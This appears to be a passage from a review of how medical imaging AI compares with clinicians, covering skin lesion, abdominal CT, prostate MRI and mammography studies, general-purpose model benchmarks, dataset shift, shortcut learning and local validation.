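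Only 25 of the studies tested the AI on outside data. The table shows the pooled figures, with 95% confidence intervals, for the 14 that also gave the same cases to health professionals.

| | AI | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

The differences are far smaller than the uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the two were equivalent. However, the pooled figures use only the most accurate result from each study that reported several. This raises the scores on both sides, and it may favour AI if researchers tried several versions of an algorithm. The figures also combine different diseases and types of image, so AI could be better at some tasks and worse at others even if the two are equivalent on average.

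A much larger review, with searches up to January 2020, found 503 studies of deep learning on medical images, 273 of which could be pooled. The pooled AUCs were 0.933 to 1 for common eye diseases, 0.864 to 0.937 for lung nodules and lung cancer, and 0.868 to 0.909 for breast cancer. Results varied greatly between studies of the same disease. These figures describe AI alone, and most of the eye studies did not compare it with doctors.

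The figures may overstate how much easier eye disease is for AI than breast cancer. Studies of retinal photographs usually compare the AI's answer with a human reading of the same photograph, and the AI can share the human's errors. Breast cancer studies more often use a biopsy or years of follow-up.

### Skin lesions in 2026

A large skin cancer study published online in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026 used a harder task than Esteva's. Anriot and colleagues assembled 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and atypical lesions. Each case had at least one ordinary photograph, an image from a dermatoscope (a magnifier with its own light), and the patient's age, sex and history. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times. They had to place each lesion in one of nine diagnostic categories, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation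 Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

The three AI systems were an early image classifier of the kind Esteva used and two versions of PanDerm, a skin disease model published in 2025. One version received only the dermatoscope image, while the other also received the ordinary photograph and the patient's details.

| Reader | Correct category out of nine |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
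| PanDerm, dermatoscope image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Early image classifier | 56.7% |

The image-only version of PanDerm beat physicians with under three years' experience of dermoscopy and matched those with three to ten. The most experienced physicians did significantly better than it, but by only two percentage points. The early classifier did worse than even the least experienced group. Nine years earlier, a network of the same type had seemed to match dermatologists at telling two kinds of lesion apart.

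On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, however, the image-only PanDerm did better than the physicians, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.78 for their combined judgement. Its specificity was 94% and theirs was 65%. The ASCO Post also gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as 0.82 for PanDerm and 0.65 for physicians. PanDerm's sensitivity must therefore have been about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions.

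Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians had higher sensitivity than the AI, and that the most experienced physicians had the highest. The higher sensitivity for physicians overall does not fit their other averages, because a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a specificity of 65% imply a sensitivity of only 65%. The published figures may come from different sets of readings. It is safer to conclude that the most experienced physicians missed the fewest cancers than to quantify physicians' overall advantage.

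Some of that advantage comes from PanDerm's strict threshold. If the model's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.91 would allow about 93% sensitivity at the physicians' specificity of 65%. A clinic that wanted to miss few cancers could choose that threshold. But the model would still be less accurate than experts at naming the disease, which matters because malignant lesions do not all need the same treatment.

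PanDerm did worse when given extra information, although doctors normally rely on it. The researchers attributed this partly to dataset shift, because the ordinary photographs in the test were more complex than those in the training data. They also suspected that the training data had too few examples of acral melanoma, which grows on the palms and soles and under the nails. It was common among the cancers that both versions missed. Dermatology Times notes that most of the physicians were French, and that most of the patients had European ancestry and few had dark skin.

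### A general model for abdominal scans

Most of the systems discussed so far look for one disease or group of diseases, but a radiologist who reads an abdominal scan has to check every organ in it, including those unrelated to the patient's complaint. In September 2026, researchers from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University published a model in *Science*, called DAMO RADAR, that attempts this. It looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures on CT scans taken with contrast dye.

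The model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and radiologists' reports on them, according to *RADAR*, the developers' summary on its release page. Nobody had to outline the abnormalities by hand. DAMO told the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) that building a model for a single disease usually takes about two years and depends heavily on such marking (*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, 2026).

Matching whole scans to whole reports had worked poorly in the abdomen, where a small abnormality is easily lost among hundreds of images of normal tissue. Zhang Jianpeng, one of DAMO's algorithm specialists, watched radiologists at work and saw that they went through the organs one at a time. His team built the same procedure into the model, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication. The model works in three steps:

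- It separates the scan into organs and other structures.
- For each finding, it measures whether that part of the scan is a closer match to a phrase saying the finding is present or to one saying it is absent.
- It displays a heat map that shows the radiologist where the suspicious area is.

The model's average AUC for the 146 findings was 0.913 across 39,160 examinations from the developers' own setting and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. When judged against pathology results in two groups of patients, its AUC for cancers of the liver, pancreas, stomach and bowel ranged from 0.891 to 0.984. The pathology results are especially useful because the model was trained on radiologists' reports and could repeat their mistakes.

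An average AUC above 0.9 can still mean many false alarms when a model checks for 146 findings. If the threshold for every finding gave 95% specificity, a patient with none of them would receive about seven false alarms on average (146 × 0.05). Even at 99% specificity, the average would be about one and a half. A radiologist would have to dismiss each false alarm, so the choice of thresholds matters more here than for a system that looks for a single disease.

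The reader study compared the model with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 of them senior and 15 junior, on scans from the same 300 patients. According to 澎湃新闻, the model's average performance was better than that of every junior radiologist and eight of the seniors, while the other three seniors did better than the model. This is strong evidence for a model with such a wide range, and the panel was much larger than the typical four experts that Nagendran and colleagues found in such studies.

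But 300 patients are few for 146 findings. A finding present in 2% of them would appear only six times, too few to show who recognises it better, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any claim about a particular disease. 澎湃新闻 also points out that radiologists normally consult the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, which this comparison left out.

When the radiologists in the same study used the model as an aid, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that junior doctors can write reports close to a senior's standard with AI but return to their former level when it is taken away. She thinks doctors should read each scan before consulting the AI.

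The developers do not present the model as ready for all abdominal scans. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper article, reports that the model needs contrast dye and is not yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms. DAMO has separate models for finding particular cancers on scans without dye, and its researchers consider the two approaches complementary.

NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin, another general model for abdominal CT, did better than similar automated tools, but this does not show how it compares with radiologists. Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (2026) describes an international study in which a single-disease system, for prostate cancer on MRI, reached an AUC of 0.89 on outside data.

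### General-purpose models on difficult scans

PanDerm and RADAR are medical systems, but many people upload scans to general-purpose multimodal models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2025, these general-purpose models did far worse than radiologists on difficult cases.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, collected 50 such cases (24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays) from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one specific diagnosis per case. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The researchers ran each model three times through its public website and averaged the scores.

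In November 2025, the same team tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases and published the result as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The table combines both sets of results.

| Reader or model | Date of AI test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the programming interface | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the website | November 2025 | 51% |
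| Radiology trainees | | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

The best score nearly doubled in three months. Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis, for example. In the same case, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix reliably and, after considering Crohn's disease, settled on intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

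It is less certain that Gemini outperformed the trainees. Datta and colleagues give the trainees' overall score as 45%, but report scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, those figures give about 56%, which would put the trainees above Gemini's website score and level with its score through the programming interface. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives the reported 30%, so the error seems to be in the human readers' scores. The radiologists' lead is too large for this error to change who scored higher.

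The choice of cases favoured the radiologists. Two of them selected the set, and they kept only cases with a single clear diagnosis that the image alone could establish. This excluded cases where an expert would hesitate between several conditions. It also made the task unlike ordinary radiology, in which the doctor has to find the abnormality in a full scan and knows why the patient was scanned. The 83% and the 30% therefore measure performance on difficult images that an expert could still diagnose.

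### Accuracy and confidence in RadLE 2.0

The team's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases. Renascence's *AI Radiology Confidence Calibration* (2026) dates its results to July 2026. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, and they can answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident correct answer earns full points, and a confident wrong answer loses the same number.

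Each of the 200 cases is worth up to ten points, for a maximum of 2,000. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 110 right and 90 wrong would score 200. A model that declined 100 cases and answered the rest with full confidence, getting 90 right and ten wrong, would score 800 despite making fewer correct diagnoses. The scoring favors the second model because a doctor can respond to "I don't know" by asking a specialist, while a confident mistake may go unnoticed.

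Radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure. The best of the 16 AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, The Decoder reports. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. Both results come from the same cases, so the size of the radiologists' lead depends on how much a study penalises confident mistakes. Many models lost points by guessing when they should have declined to answer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine were especially prone to guessing and were often wrong.

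These scores show how quickly a general statement about AI and radiologists can go out of date. In August 2025, no general-purpose model reached half the radiologists' accuracy on the first set of cases. By July 2026, the best models were nearly as accurate as radiologists on the second set. The two sets differ, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but it is substantial. Developers have released newer models since July.

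### Where general-purpose models fail

A model that misreads a scan may have missed the abnormality, or seen it and drawn the wrong conclusion. *ABRA*, a benchmark from May 2026, helps separate difficulty reading images from difficulty using software. It tests AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions, in a program for viewing scans. Each task has one version in which the agent receives the correct findings and has to enter them, and another in which it has to work them out from the images.

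When given the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking abnormalities and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. Without the findings, their scores fell to 0.02 and 0.03, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.69 to 0.16. The agents could operate the program but could not place a mark on the right part of the image.

The models did better when they classified mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.50 and GPT-5.4 0.32. A model can therefore classify a mammogram correctly without being able to show where the abnormality is, which would give a radiologist little help in checking its answer.

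A model may answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes text-only models as a control, and its title states the conclusion. A question about a chest X-ray can contain clues, and some findings are so common that a guess will often be right. High marks on a set of questions are therefore weaker evidence that a model can read images than high marks for finding disease in unlabelled images.

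Written answers are also difficult to score. The company Harrison.ai compared its own radiology model with general-purpose ones in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). On open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest for findings and diagnosis, at 31.9%, but the company acknowledges that this may be because its answers were in an unexpected format. Only 69 of the cases were still usable, because a US government archive of teaching images had closed, and the company considers that too few for a fair comparison.

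### ChatGPT-5.2 and mammograms

In a more clinical study, Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking on mammograms from 100 women in Saudi Arabia who had gone on to have a biopsy. Their paper, *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, compares the model's answers with the radiologists' original reports. The biopsies found cancer in 61 of the women.

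| | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 61 | 58 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 95.1% | 82.0% |
| Women without cancer cleared, out of 39 | 4 | 22 |
| Specificity | 10.3% | 56.4% |
| Correct overall | 62% | 72% |

ChatGPT flagged 93 of the 100 women, so a headline saying it finds more breast cancers than radiologists would be misleading, even though its sensitivity was higher. Flagging every mammogram as suspicious would have found all 61 cancers and been right 61% of the time, almost exactly ChatGPT's overall score.

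The radiologists appear to have been better than ChatGPT at telling healthy women from those with disease, so the model's results do not simply reflect a more cautious threshold. If levels of suspicion follow a bell curve in each group, radiologists who flagged enough women to reach 95.1% sensitivity would still have cleared about 11 of the 39 healthy women (28%), whereas ChatGPT cleared four. This estimate is rough because there were so few healthy women.

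The choice of cases probably made the radiologists look worse than they are. Women whose mammograms look normal seldom have a biopsy, so the study left out most of the healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear. For this reason, Alarifi and colleagues warn that the results do not apply to ordinary screening. In a screening programme, a reader with 10% specificity would recall nine in ten healthy women.

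ChatGPT also had trouble locating what it flagged. It named the correct breast for 37 of the 61 women with cancer, which is not clearly better than chance. Among the types of abnormality, it did worst on microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, with a sensitivity of 25%. Many of its false alarms were harmless structures or marks at the edge of the image.

Some of the readings may come from an earlier model than GPT-5.2. The researchers say they used the same prompt for all evaluations from 1 September 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.2 until that December.

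## Accuracy at other hospitals and in other patients

An AI system that reads scans well at one hospital may do worse at another, where the patients, scanners and staff habits differ. External validation measures any loss of accuracy by testing the system on data from places or times not used to build it.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x be the image and y the disease, with y = 1 for a patient who has it and y = 0 for one who does not. P(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(y) how common the disease is. P(y|x) is the probability of disease given a particular image, which is what a classifier tries to estimate. Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of images and disease, P(x, y), differs between the developers' data and the data the system meets in use. There are two ways to break it down:

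P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Three things can change:

- **P(x), the mix of images (covariate shift).** A hospital starts taking more X-rays with portable machines. Blurred images become more common, but any given image still implies the same chance of pneumonia.
- **P(y), the prevalence (label shift).** A system developed in a specialist clinic moves to a screening programme. The disease looks the same but is much rarer.
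- **P(y|x), the meaning of an image (concept shift).** Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give an example. At one hospital, their software labelled an X-ray positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The labels from two other institutions were stricter, so identical images could have different labels.

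The categories overlap, because a fall in prevalence also lowers the probability of disease for any given image. But if the disease still looks the same, that change follows a simple rule, and recalibration can repair it. Recalibration converts a system's scores into new probabilities without changing the order in which it ranks patients. For a change in prevalence, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease in the group ÷ old odds of disease in the group)

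Suppose a system built at a hospital where 30% of patients have a disease estimates from an image that someone has a 50% chance of having it, which is odds of 1. At a hospital where only 1% of patients have the disease, the odds for the same image would be 1 × (1/99) ÷ (30/70), or about 0.024, which is a 2.3% chance.

If the mix of images changes, the system needs no repair as long as it already reads the newly common kind well. If it reads them badly, it will rank those patients' risks incorrectly. Recalibration cannot fix this ranking or improve the AUC within a group, because it keeps patients in the same order. Instead, the system needs further training on such images, or the hospital needs to take better ones. Recalibration can repair concept shift only if higher scores still mean higher risk and only the probabilities attached to the scores are wrong.

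### A worked example of a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients, and 30% of those at hospital A have the disease, compared with 1% at hospital B. A model learns only to recognise which hospital took each picture, and flags everyone from hospital A.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
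|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Patients without the disease | 700 | 990 | 1,690 |
| Of these, cleared | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. It looks like a mediocre but useful test on the pooled data. Within either hospital, however, it gives every patient the same score, so it is no better than chance.

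The usual way of testing a model would not reveal this, because developers test it on a random part of their data that they set aside, and that part comes from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. To detect the problem, they would have to calculate the results for each hospital separately or test the model at a third one.

### Pneumonia at three institutions

Zech and colleagues did both with real X-rays. They rebuilt CheXNet, the Stanford pneumonia system, and trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. For the outside test, they used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana, where the share was 1.0%. The table shows the results, with the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each group.

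| Test images | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 70.6% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 45.1% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 23.4% |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 23.0% |

The model's AUC was slightly higher in Indiana than at either of the hospitals it had trained on. The pooled AUC of 0.931 overstated the model's accuracy, since ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

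A separate network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall and only the split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the model's AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut more when it was more informative, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were from patients with pneumonia.

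The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so recognising the scanner would help a model predict the diagnosis.

In the same study, a model trained only at Mount Sinai greatly overstated the risk at the NIH. Recalibration could largely correct that error, but not the drop in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717.

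### COVID-19 X-rays

During the pandemic, many researchers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another. This was an extreme case of the two-hospital example, with a prevalence of 100% in one source and 0% in the other, so a model could score perfectly by recognising only the source.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models on 408 X-rays of people with COVID-19, taken from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 NIH X-rays of people without it. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which came from hospitals more similar to each other, also did badly on outside data.

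The researchers then altered the images to find out what the models relied on. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the negative image, this multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described these text markers and differences in positioning as medically irrelevant when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work.

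DeGrave and colleagues also considered concept shift. X-rays in publications usually show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and some may have had normal-looking lungs. They therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap in performance remained.

External validation can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at every hospital, a model that recognises a patient's sex will keep some of its accuracy wherever researchers test it. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model may learn to detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The model could pass tests at many hospitals but miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet.

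More careful data collection helps, but it is hard to prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one irrelevant difference between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave had taken his Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV, and paired them with negative images from elsewhere. A collection can therefore pass these two checks and still lead to shortcuts when researchers combine it with another.

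The wider research on COVID-19 was no more reliable. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest images, and found 2,212 papers from January to October 2020. The published version of their review covers the 62 studies that passed checks on relevance and quality, and concludes that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

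An earlier version covered 61 studies, 47 of which had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One study reported an external test but used images the model had already trained on. Some datasets used children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a model could succeed by telling a child's chest from an adult's. Reported accuracy for the X-ray models still ranged from 88% to 99%.

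### Questions answered without the image

Multimodal models can sometimes answer questions about an image from the wording alone. The 2026 study mentioned earlier found that text-only models can answer some questions about chest X-rays. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues at Microsoft chose 175 questions written for doctors in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got about 38% right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

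The model may have used clues in the questions, or some of the questions may have been in its training data, a problem that also affects tests on written cases.

A model that answers correctly without the image may be using real evidence, such as the patient's age and symptoms, rather than a shortcut. A doctor would use that evidence too. The useful measure of image reading is therefore the gain in accuracy from adding the image. A model that scores 80% with the image and 70% without it has a gain of ten percentage points. Few published comparisons with doctors report both scores or give the doctors the same text-only test.

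### Prostate MRI in 12 countries

SCARLET-1, a prostate MRI study published in October 2026, tested a single AI system at far more hospitals than most earlier studies had. It grew out of the PI-CAI project. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI* reports that PI-CAI trained its first system on scans from the Netherlands and tested it on 1,000 scans from the Netherlands and Norway. For comparison, 62 radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test scans. The AI found the same share of cancers as the radiologists and raised half as many false alarms, according to UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025). But all the scans came from two European countries, so nobody knew how well the system would work elsewhere.

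For the new study, the team trained a faster version on about 18,400 scans. The scans came from hospitals in 14 countries and 26 cities, including Guangzhou, Hanoi, Nairobi and San Francisco, according to the study plan, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025). The external test included 1,974 men from 20 other cities in 12 countries who had taken part in three earlier trials. One trial enrolled men referred for diagnosis in 18 cities, and the other two were screening trials in Stockholm and London.

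The system looked for cancers of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, which are more likely than the lowest grade to need treatment. The main measure was how often its answer agreed with the patient's standard diagnosis, which came from a biopsy if there was one and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. The table combines results from Hall and from *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) with estimates from the study plan. The last column is calculated from the plan's prevalence figures (30%, 17% and 4%).

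| Group | Men | AI's AUC | AI's agreement | Radiologists' estimated agreement | Agreement if everyone were cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 18 cities | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.4% | 70% |
| Screening, Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% | about 75% | 83% |
| Screening, London | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% | 72.8% | 96% |

The AI's lead of about 15 percentage points is much less impressive than it looks, because the figures in the fifth column are estimates and did not come from radiologists at the trial hospitals. Saha and colleagues based them on the 62 radiologists who had read the 400 older scans, and adjusted for prevalence. Those radiologists had agreed with the standard diagnosis in 89.5% of men with cancer and 58.1% of men without it. For a group in which 30% have cancer, their estimated overall agreement is 0.30 × 89.5 + 0.70 × 58.1 = 67.5%.

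The radiologists and the AI also used different thresholds. The radiologists' threshold favoured sensitivity, while the AI's maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In a simulation in the study plan, a system with an AUC of 0.85 agreed with the diagnosis 77.2% of the time with a threshold set like the AI's, but 67.0% of the time when its specificity matched the radiologists'. The second figure is almost identical to the estimate for radiologists, so most of the AI's apparent lead could come from the threshold.

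Agreement is also a weak test when few men have cancer. The AI passed if its agreement was no more than five percentage points below the estimate for radiologists, after allowing for chance. A program that cleared every man would have passed in all three groups. The AUCs are better evidence of the AI's accuracy than the agreement figures, because they show that it distinguishes men with cancer from men without it.

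According to the plan, 33% of men in the diagnostic group, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London never had a biopsy because their scans had looked clear. If the AI found a cancer that the experts had missed in one of these men, the main analysis counted the finding as an error. Saha and colleagues chose agreement as their measure because of these missing biopsies, and advise caution in interpreting it. Hall quotes their conclusion that the AI was "comparable" to standard readings, which fits the evidence better than a claim that it was superior.

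The consequences for patients differed between the two screening groups. At a stricter threshold, the AI found over 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in Stockholm but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers as radiologists and reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. A hospital in one city could not have predicted its own results from the other city's.

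Yesil reports that accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. Of 25 sites, seven had an AUC below 0.80 and eight had an AUC of at least 0.90. Some of this spread is probably chance, since the diagnostic group averaged only about 26 men per city. Scan quality seems to have mattered more than who the patients were. The AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on poor ones. Poor scans are harder for radiologists too, but the published comparison does not show whether their accuracy falls as much.

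Other prostate studies have found weaknesses in particular groups of men. *AI prostate MRI misses specificity* reports that a system tested on just over 1,300 screening scans raised too many false alarms, although it could broadly separate men with significant cancer from the rest. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, December 2026) describes a test on 600 patients in which the AUC was 0.813 overall but significantly lower for men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it at once. SCARLET-1 could not have detected this problem because its external test excluded men previously diagnosed with prostate cancer.

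### Differences between patient groups

A system can be accurate on average and still miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the classifiers labelled a sick patient as having no abnormality. This error was generally more common in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still in people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

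The cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pointed out that the groups also differed in how common disease was and perhaps in how accurate the labels were. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so any errors in the reports would carry over into the labels. Using a single threshold for everyone can also produce different miss rates, even if the system ranks patients equally well within each group. Setting a separate threshold for each group would correct that problem, but it would not correct a failure to recognise the disease.

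Shortcuts may also cause gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. AI can often identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do, and a model could use this as a shortcut in its diagnosis. Yang and colleagues (2024) studied X-rays and images of the skin and eye. The models that encoded the most information about patients' age, sex or race tended to have the largest gaps. Training methods that discourage such shortcuts narrowed the gaps on new images from the same source, but the improvement often disappeared at other hospitals, so fairness, like accuracy, has to be measured again at each one.

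Yesil reports that age, ethnicity and baseline risk changed the AUC in SCARLET-1 by only about 0.02 on average. This is encouraging, but more than half of the patients in the external test came from the Stockholm trial, which had not recorded ethnicity. Saha and colleagues also had too few men in some groups to rule out larger differences.

### Whether doctors lose accuracy too

Comparing an AI system at an unfamiliar hospital with doctors at their own would be unfair, because doctors also learn from the patients and equipment they know. The PI-CAI study suggests that they read scans less accurately in other conditions. In routine practice, the hospitals' own radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 69.0% on the 1,000 test scans, while the 62 visiting readers had 89.4% and 57.7% on 400 of them. Unfamiliar scans can explain only part of this gap, because the hospital radiologists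 also had the patients' histories and could consult colleagues. Their readings also helped decide who got a biopsy, which makes their own misses harder to detect.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested an AI system and radiologists on the same cases from outside hospitals. The system checks children's abdominal X-rays for a bowel that has folded into itself. Across repeated training runs, its average AUC fell from 0.928 on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data to 0.843 on data from two others. On 158 children from those two hospitals, the final version still scored 0.862, compared with 0.640 for three radiologists.

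The radiologists answered only yes or no, so each of their AUCs was the average of one sensitivity and one specificity. Scored the same way, the AI would get 0.817, still well ahead. However, two of the three radiologists were trainees, and doctors normally settle this diagnosis by ultrasound, which is more than 97% accurate. The result shows that a system can lose accuracy at a new hospital and still outperform the available readers at a narrow task. The radiologists read no cases from the original hospitals, so it is unknown whether they lost accuracy too.

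To find that out, researchers would need AI and doctors to read cases from both places:

extra loss for AI = (AI's accuracy at home − AI's accuracy elsewhere) − (doctors' accuracy at home − doctors' accuracy elsewhere)

Suppose the AI's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and the doctors' from 0.88 to 0.84. Harder cases might explain half of the AI's drop.

A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs a simpler comparison between the AI and the doctors who would otherwise read the scans. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) comes close by comparing a commercial system with the original readings at British hospitals that did not supply its training data. EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection* describes a trial, PARADIGM, that will go further. Its researchers plan to recruit 500 men in several countries and have an AI system and a radiologist independently read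 each man's scan during his ordinary care.

### Local validation and monitoring

Saha and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a system on their own patients before using it and keep checking it afterwards. In a local validation, a hospital runs the system on a consecutive series of its own scans, compares the system's results with confirmed diagnoses, and chooses a threshold that suits its patients and the number of follow-up tests it can provide.

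There is good evidence that choosing a local threshold can correct large errors. De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on past mammograms from a regional screening programme in Britain. At the threshold set in advance, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests. A threshold adjusted to local data cut this to 13.0%, although the programme recalled only 5.0%. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, even though the AI had not changed, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

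Performance can also differ within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays that their institution had collected over overlapping periods, and found an AUC of 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. One successful local test therefore does not guarantee similar performance in later patients.

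The main obstacle to local testing is the number of cases needed. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 138 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). If 30% of the patients scanned have the disease, about 460 scans would be enough. In breast screening, with about seven cancers per 1,000 women, the hospital would need almost 20,000 mammograms, and several times more to check each age or ethnic group separately. Small hospitals would have to pool their data, which could hide the local differences they want to find.

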